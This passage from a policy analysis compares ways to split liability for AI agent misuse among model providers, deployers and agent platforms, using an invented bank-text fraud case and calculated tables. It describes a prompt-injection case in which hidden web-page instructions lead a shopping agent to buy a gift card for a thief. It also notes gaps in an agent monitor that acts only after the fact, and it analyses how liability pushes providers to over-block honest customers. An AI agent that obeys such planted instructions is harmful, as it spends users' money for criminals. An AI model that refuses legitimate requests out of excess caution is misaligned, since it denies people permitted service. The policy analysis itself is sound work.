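Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month, focuses on making it easier to prove what the user agreed to. The user digitally signs a "mandate" that either approves an exact basket and price or sets limits within which the agent can buy on its own. Who pays still depends on card rules, contracts and the law.

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to £200 on running shoes, and hidden instructions on a web page lead it to buy a £180 gift card for a thief. The shop sees a valid payment from an approved agent, and the card issuer sees an ordinary amount. The agent platform has the best chance of noticing that the purchase doesn't match the user's request.

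In OpenAI's tests, 0.21% of such attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors agents for actions outside the user's instructions, but the monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can happen before it intervenes. With one of the ways developers connect to the model, the monitor can't link separate requests or automatically pause the conversation. Like the late bank alerts in Singapore, a warning that arrives after an instant payment is too late to stop it.

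US law may not protect the user either. Banks generally have to refund unauthorised debits, but not those made by someone the customer gave the card to, unless the customer had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The rule predates AI agents, and it is unclear whether giving card details to software counts as giving someone the card. A platform could avoid many of these disputes by asking the user to approve every purchase above £50. That would give the user a chance to stop the gift card purchase, but it would also delay every legitimate purchase above £50 until the user replied.

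## Ways to divide liability for AI misuse, tested on one case

A man claiming to be a florist signs up for a customer-messaging product. The company that sells the product, the deployer, built it on a model from another company, the provider, and an agent platform runs it. Over a week, the man's agent texts thousands of people in a bank's name and answers those who reply. One of them moves £10,000 to a "safe account", and the man disappears with it. The phone company and the two banks may owe the victim something, but this section covers only how much the provider, the deployer and the agent platform should pay.

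Suppose that, if each firm faced the whole loss alone, an agent platform would find it worthwhile to catch 80% of such frauds, a deployer 50% and a model provider 25%. The platform catches the most because it can see thousands of texts going out, while the provider sees only wording that a real bank might use. Suppose also that wrongly stopping an honest customer costs society £20, of which the firm bears £4. These figures are invented, and the results below follow from them and the formulas in the earlier sections.

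| Rule | Provider catches | Deployer catches | Platform catches | Fraud that gets through | Total cost | Blocking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 8% | 18% | 60% | 30% | £5,720 | 0.20% |
| Provider pays everything | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | £8,750 | 0.04% (provider only) |
| Equal thirds | 6% | 12% | 22% | 64% | £6,970 | 0.12% |
| Shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, with a charge for wrong blocks | 3% | 9% | 35% | 57% | £6,580 | 0.20% |

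The total cost per attempted fraud is the expected fraud loss plus spending on detection. It leaves out the harm to honest customers, which depends mainly on the threshold. Joint and several liability can match the second or third row, depending on who can pay. A waterfall has no row because its results depend on the duties in the list.

### Full liability on the provider

If the provider pays the whole £10,000, the other two firms have no financial reason to prevent the fraud, even though they can see more of it than the provider can. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears no liability tends to invest too little in doing so.

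The provider also blocks too readily. At a threshold of 0.04%, it would turn away up to 2,500 honest customers to stop one fraud, when society should accept at most 500. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan predicts the same behaviour, because a developer that must pay whenever someone misuses a piece of code has a strong reason to withhold it, even from a user who is probably innocent.

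A more accurate filter would save the provider only £4 for each honest customer it avoided blocking. The provider might benefit more from making deployers check who their customers are. It would also want abuse reports from the other two firms, which gain nothing by sending them. But a large provider can make reports a condition of using its model, so sharing might work better than we would expect from the firms' incentives alone.

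### Equal thirds, and joint and several liability

If each of the three firms bears a third of the liability, all of them make some effort, but they free-ride on one another. Each would turn away up to 833 honest customers to stop one fraud. Each firm over-blocks less than the provider would under full liability, but all three now do it. A firm still gains only £4 for each honest customer that better accuracy keeps it from turning away.

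If the florist attempts another £10,000 fraud through the same three firms, a warning that stops it saves each firm £3,333. If he moves to a rival platform, his old platform saves nothing by warning the rival. The model provider may well supply both platforms, so it has the most reason to pass warnings on.

Joint and several liability appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The rule would apply to any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of harm from a defective model. (The florist's victim might still get nothing, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses and the bill does not define harm to include them.)

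If all three firms can pay and a court divides the loss equally, they behave as they would with equal thirds. Almost any company can pay £10,000. But if the florist's agent defrauds 1,000 people, the loss is £10 million, and a deployer with five employees can't pay its share. If the platform can't either, the provider bears the whole loss and sets its threshold at 0.04%. It would probably also refuse to supply small deployers, or require them to buy insurance first.

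Joint and several liability could also discourage abuse reports. A report shows when a firm first became suspicious, and other firms' lawyers can use it in a dispute over how much each firm pays. Under the model bill, courts would consider each firm's "access to information about the model's behavior and risks". A firm that kept no data could argue that it had little access. The bill partly addresses this by requiring frontier developers to keep records for six years and letting courts draw conclusions against a developer that can't produce them. It doesn't require this of deployers or agent platforms, which may know more than the developer about a fraud like this one.

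### A waterfall of listed duties

Suppose a regulator checks the platform first, then the deployer, then the provider. The platform must hold any batch of more than 500 texts from a new account until a staff member has looked at it. The deployer must check the customer's business documents, and the provider must act on an abuse report within one working day.

The fake florist signs up with documents stolen from a real one and sends 450 texts a day. Nobody reports him until the money has gone. All three firms have done their duties, so the victim bears the £10,000 loss.

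Each firm makes the effort the list requires and has no reason to do more. The platform's limit is 500 texts, whatever the chance of fraud, so it gains nothing from a better detector. The list also discourages firms from sharing information, because a report creates a duty for the provider, which is safer if it never receives one. However, a real florist with 600 customers can find out about the limit and plan around it, which is harder with a secret risk score.

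### Shares based on what each firm could see

A tribunal might instead assign the platform 50% of the loss, the deployer 30% and the provider 20%, to reflect how much of the fraud each could have seen. To prevent over-blocking, it would divide the £20 cost of a wrong block in the same proportions. Each already bears £4 of that cost, so the platform would owe another £6, the deployer another £2 and the provider nothing more. All three would then block at the socially optimal threshold of 0.20%.

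Nobody could review every block, but a regulator could check a random one in 100 and charge the platform £600 for each mistake it found. Avoiding a wrongful block would then be worth £10 to the platform, compared with £4 under the other rules.

The rule does less to encourage effort. More than half of the fraud still gets through, because the firms' shares of the loss add up to one and they free-ride. Putting the whole loss on the platform would do better in this example, at a total cost of £6,000. But that requires knowing in advance which firm will be best placed to spot misuse, and with a criminal who wanted malicious code, that might be the provider.

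The shares also have to depend on what each firm could have seen at reasonable cost. If they depended on what it did see, a platform could reduce its share by deleting its logs. The tribunal should also reduce the share of a firm that warned the others promptly, because otherwise firms might withhold warnings that could be used to prove what they knew.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes something similar for the websites and services that AI agents visit. These sites and services would be liable if they arbitrarily shut out certified agents, and they would have to log a technical reason for each refusal. Companies that supply agents would be liable for actions outside the user's instructions, and the riskier ones might have to carry insurance or post a bond.

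### Strict liability and its critics

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI developers, argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but ignore whether the trip was worth the risk. An AI company could likewise follow standard safety practices and escape liability for a model it should never have released. Strict liability makes the company weigh the whole risk and lets the people who know most about the precautions choose them.

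Even so, Weil's proposals would probably not make the provider pay for the florist's fraud. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that makes the developer pay only if neither the user nor a firm that modified the system intended or could have foreseen the wrongdoing, and the florist intended it. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Weil says he would apply strict liability to each abnormally dangerous step in the chain and negligence to the rest. Sending texts for florists hardly counts as abnormally dangerous, so negligence would apply.

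The strongest reply is Ramakrishnan's point that a developer earns only part of the value its model creates, so making it pay for all the harm will lead it to withhold useful answers. Weil proposes subsidising the valuable uses. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy doesn't change the developer's decision about a particular risky request, and that a subsidy precise enough to do so would be very hard to run. A charge for wrongful blocks faces the same difficulty, because it also depends on judging individual requests. Checking blocks at random would make the charge cheaper to run, but someone would still have to decide which blocks were wrong.

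Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence is broader than Weil allows. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone, and they could treat the release of a model the same way. When a model clearly malfunctions, he would let a jury infer carelessness without further proof. That would help someone whose agent started stealing on its own, but it would do much less for the florist's victim, since writing a polite text about an account is not obviously a malfunction.

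### Deployers, safe harbours and immunity

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues that liability should attach to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan cites this view but calls a complete exemption for developers indefensible. The best argument for Ng's view is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its maker to foresee, while the deployer picks one use and deals with the customers. For example, if a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, it seems odd to hold the model's supplier liable.

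But deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes. The florist's deployer can check his documents, but it can't repair the provider's filter or pay 1,000 victims. Holding users liable helps even less when the user is a criminal nobody can find.

According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI has backed an Illinois safe-harbour bill that would protect developers from liability if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers only critical harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, so it would not affect the florist's case.

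ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from a US policy group, explains that such immunity makes it safer for a company to be open about its practices, which may let others prevent harm before it happens. Ramakrishnan similarly worries that, under liability, a company that investigates its own risks creates evidence for the people who sue it. But a firm can publish a report and still be careless, and the Illinois bill would protect a developer that was merely careless. A firm also gains little from doing more than the conditions require, as is already the case for Singapore's phone companies.

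Dickinson gives the main argument against intermediary liability in general, that no firm can review everything its users post, so it will censor them to avoid liability. He would still allow claims over harm that a firm could have prevented by redesigning its service instead of moderating content. The florist's victim could then sue the platform for letting a new account send thousands of texts, but not for failing to recognise the scam from their wording.

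That line is appealing because a sending limit works without anyone judging what customers write. It is less clear for AI because the provider's own model wrote the text, and an automatic filter is both part of the product's design and a way of moderating content. Immunity is also not the legal default. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that ordinary liability applies to software unless a statute provides an exception.

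Congress may settle some of this. Representative Lori Trahan's bill, the CLAIM Act, would help third parties bring claims against AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, are preparing their own liability bills (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

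### Where the comparison with payments breaks down

A British bank that shares a fraud loss knows the amount, the sending account and the receiving account, and the rule caps each claim at £85,000. The florist's fraud is similar because it ended in a bank transfer. If his agent had stolen a hospital's patient records instead, the harm would be spread over thousands of people, and much of it would have no price. He could also have used one company's model to write the texts and another's to choose the recipients. The victim would then struggle to show which provider was involved, especially if neither had kept the prompts.

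AI misuse could also cost more than any firm can pay. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to max out at around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths.

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. The last three columns below are calculated from his figures.

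| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

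Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would leave society about $1.6 billion better off. Negligence does better if courts require the advanced programme, because complying costs the developer $50 million and falling short costs $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer saves $140 million by not complying. So on Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence doesn't give the developer enough reason to adopt the comprehensive programme, although he thinks the reason is significant. This supports his broader conclusion that governments need to regulate these risks before harm occurs.

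Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that rival AI companies cover whatever the responsible company can't pay, with larger shares for riskier companies. Each would have a reason to watch the others and to share safety tools. A company might take more risks if its rivals paid, so Friedman suggests using up the responsible company's assets first. The scheme is based on the funds that protect customers of failed insurers, and nobody has tried it on AI. It would also give companies a reason to press each other to block more, since they would share liability for a catastrophe but not the losses from wrong refusals.

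### One threshold for scams and another for catastrophes

Suppose a harmful biology request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a £1 trillion catastrophe, and wrongly blocking a request costs £20. The right threshold for blocking is then about a one in 50,000 chance that the request is harmful, compared with one in 500 for the florist's £10,000 fraud.

A fully liable provider that can pay only £10 billion would treat the two requests alike, because its expected loss is £10,000 in both cases. It would refuse either request once the chance of misuse reached about one in 2,500. That threshold is five times too strict for the scam text and 20 times too lenient for the biology request. Greater liability can't correct the threshold for the biology request, because the provider can't pay more than £10 billion.

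This is a reason to use different rules for the two kinds of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) does so by limiting strict liability to disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure.

To address harms too large to pay for, Weil would also have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the risk the company took, and would be largest where preventing the smaller harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. A fake bank text is weak evidence of the risk of a pandemic, so the florist's victim should get £10,000, with no punitive damages added.

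### Models that anyone can download

Some fraud in Britain may have moved to international payments after the reimbursement rule excluded them. Similarly, if a commercial provider refuses the florist's request, the florist can use an openly released model instead.

If half the criminals a provider blocks switch to a downloaded model and succeed just as often, blocking a criminal prevents only £5,000 of fraud on average. Society's threshold then doubles to about 0.40%. The provider's stays at 0.04%, because it owes nothing for fraud committed after the criminal leaves. It would be ten times too strict, turning away honest customers even though half the fraud it blocked would still happen through downloaded models.

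The florist still needs someone to send his texts, whichever model wrote them, so rules for agent platforms and phone companies lose less of their effect than rules for providers.

Making developers of open models liable is possible but awkward. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would make them liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. But they can't refuse a request or suspend a user, so liability could affect only what they release and how they train it. Ramakrishnan adds that victims may be unable to prove which open model a criminal used, whereas a commercial provider has logs. A developer that fears lawsuits could therefore have a reason to release its model openly, even though that is riskier.

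### Whether contracts would undo the split

Suppose the law sets equal thirds, and the provider's standard terms make the deployer repay the provider's share. The provider then has nothing at stake, and the deployer is liable for £6,667. If the deployer can't pay, the law no longer encourages the effort it was meant to.

Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. The developer could still raise its prices to pay for expected claims, but that would be less harmful than such a contract, because the developer would keep the money it saved by preventing a fraud.

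But some contracts improve on the legal split. In the florist example, having the platform bear the whole loss, instead of splitting it equally among the three firms, would save £970 per attempted fraud, which the firms could share. A ban on shifting the provider's share would prevent this. LawAI, a legal research institute, would give firms wide freedom to divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who had no chance to negotiate.

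The firms won't necessarily choose the division of liability that prevents the most harm. In Xiao's model of online medicine, the platform sets the doctors' share of liability to suit its own costs, and its choice moves further from what is best for society as mistakes become more serious. Honest customers also have no say in the contract, though they bear £16 of the £20 cost of each wrong block. All three firms may therefore favour a contract that saves them money by blocking more people.

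### Features worth building in

Nobody has tested a shared-loss rule on AI misuse, so the case for each of these features rests on other industries or on theory.

Published false-positive rates would let customers and regulators see whether a fall in fraud came from better detection. Firms can measure these rates, since AI companies already publish some, and British evaluators could not judge the payment rules without them. The claim that publication would make firms more careful is an inference. Platforms and deployers should report their rates too, because the provider's rate does not measure their mistakes.

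Some evidence supports letting customers appeal. Thai reviewers found wrongly frozen accounts, but most people who asked for help never got a decision. If the platform suspends an honest florist's account, it should therefore give the florist a reason and a deadline for deciding the appeal. Random checks should also cover customers who don't appeal. The idea that firms would use successful appeals to improve their filters is an inference.

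The platform could also hold the florist's bulk texts while letting him answer customers one at a time. Thai banks and AI companies already use partial restrictions like this. The claim that these restrictions do less harm than a full suspension is mostly inferred.

A cap on each ordinary claim would make losses easier to insure and give providers less reason to drop small deployers. This is an inference from the theory of insolvency. A cap per claim doesn't limit the total from 1,000 simultaneous claims, so deployers and platforms might also need insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Caps make little sense for catastrophes because firms already have too little to lose from them.

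Indirect evidence supports a charge for wrongful blocks. When American states limited damages, doctors performed more caesareans, which suggests that liability for needless intervention had deterred them. The size of the charge and the use of random checks are inferred from the blocking rule.

Firms also need protection when they share a suspicion in good faith. Mozambique's SIM-swap check is reasonable evidence that sharing information prevents fraud, but it doesn't show that legal protection leads to more sharing, which is an inference. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a recent American move in this direction, which urges agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. For ordinary fraud, the protection should cover an honest warning about the florist but not a careless one. The firm that receives the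 warning should check the evidence before cutting him off, so that it doesn't repeat another platform's false positive.
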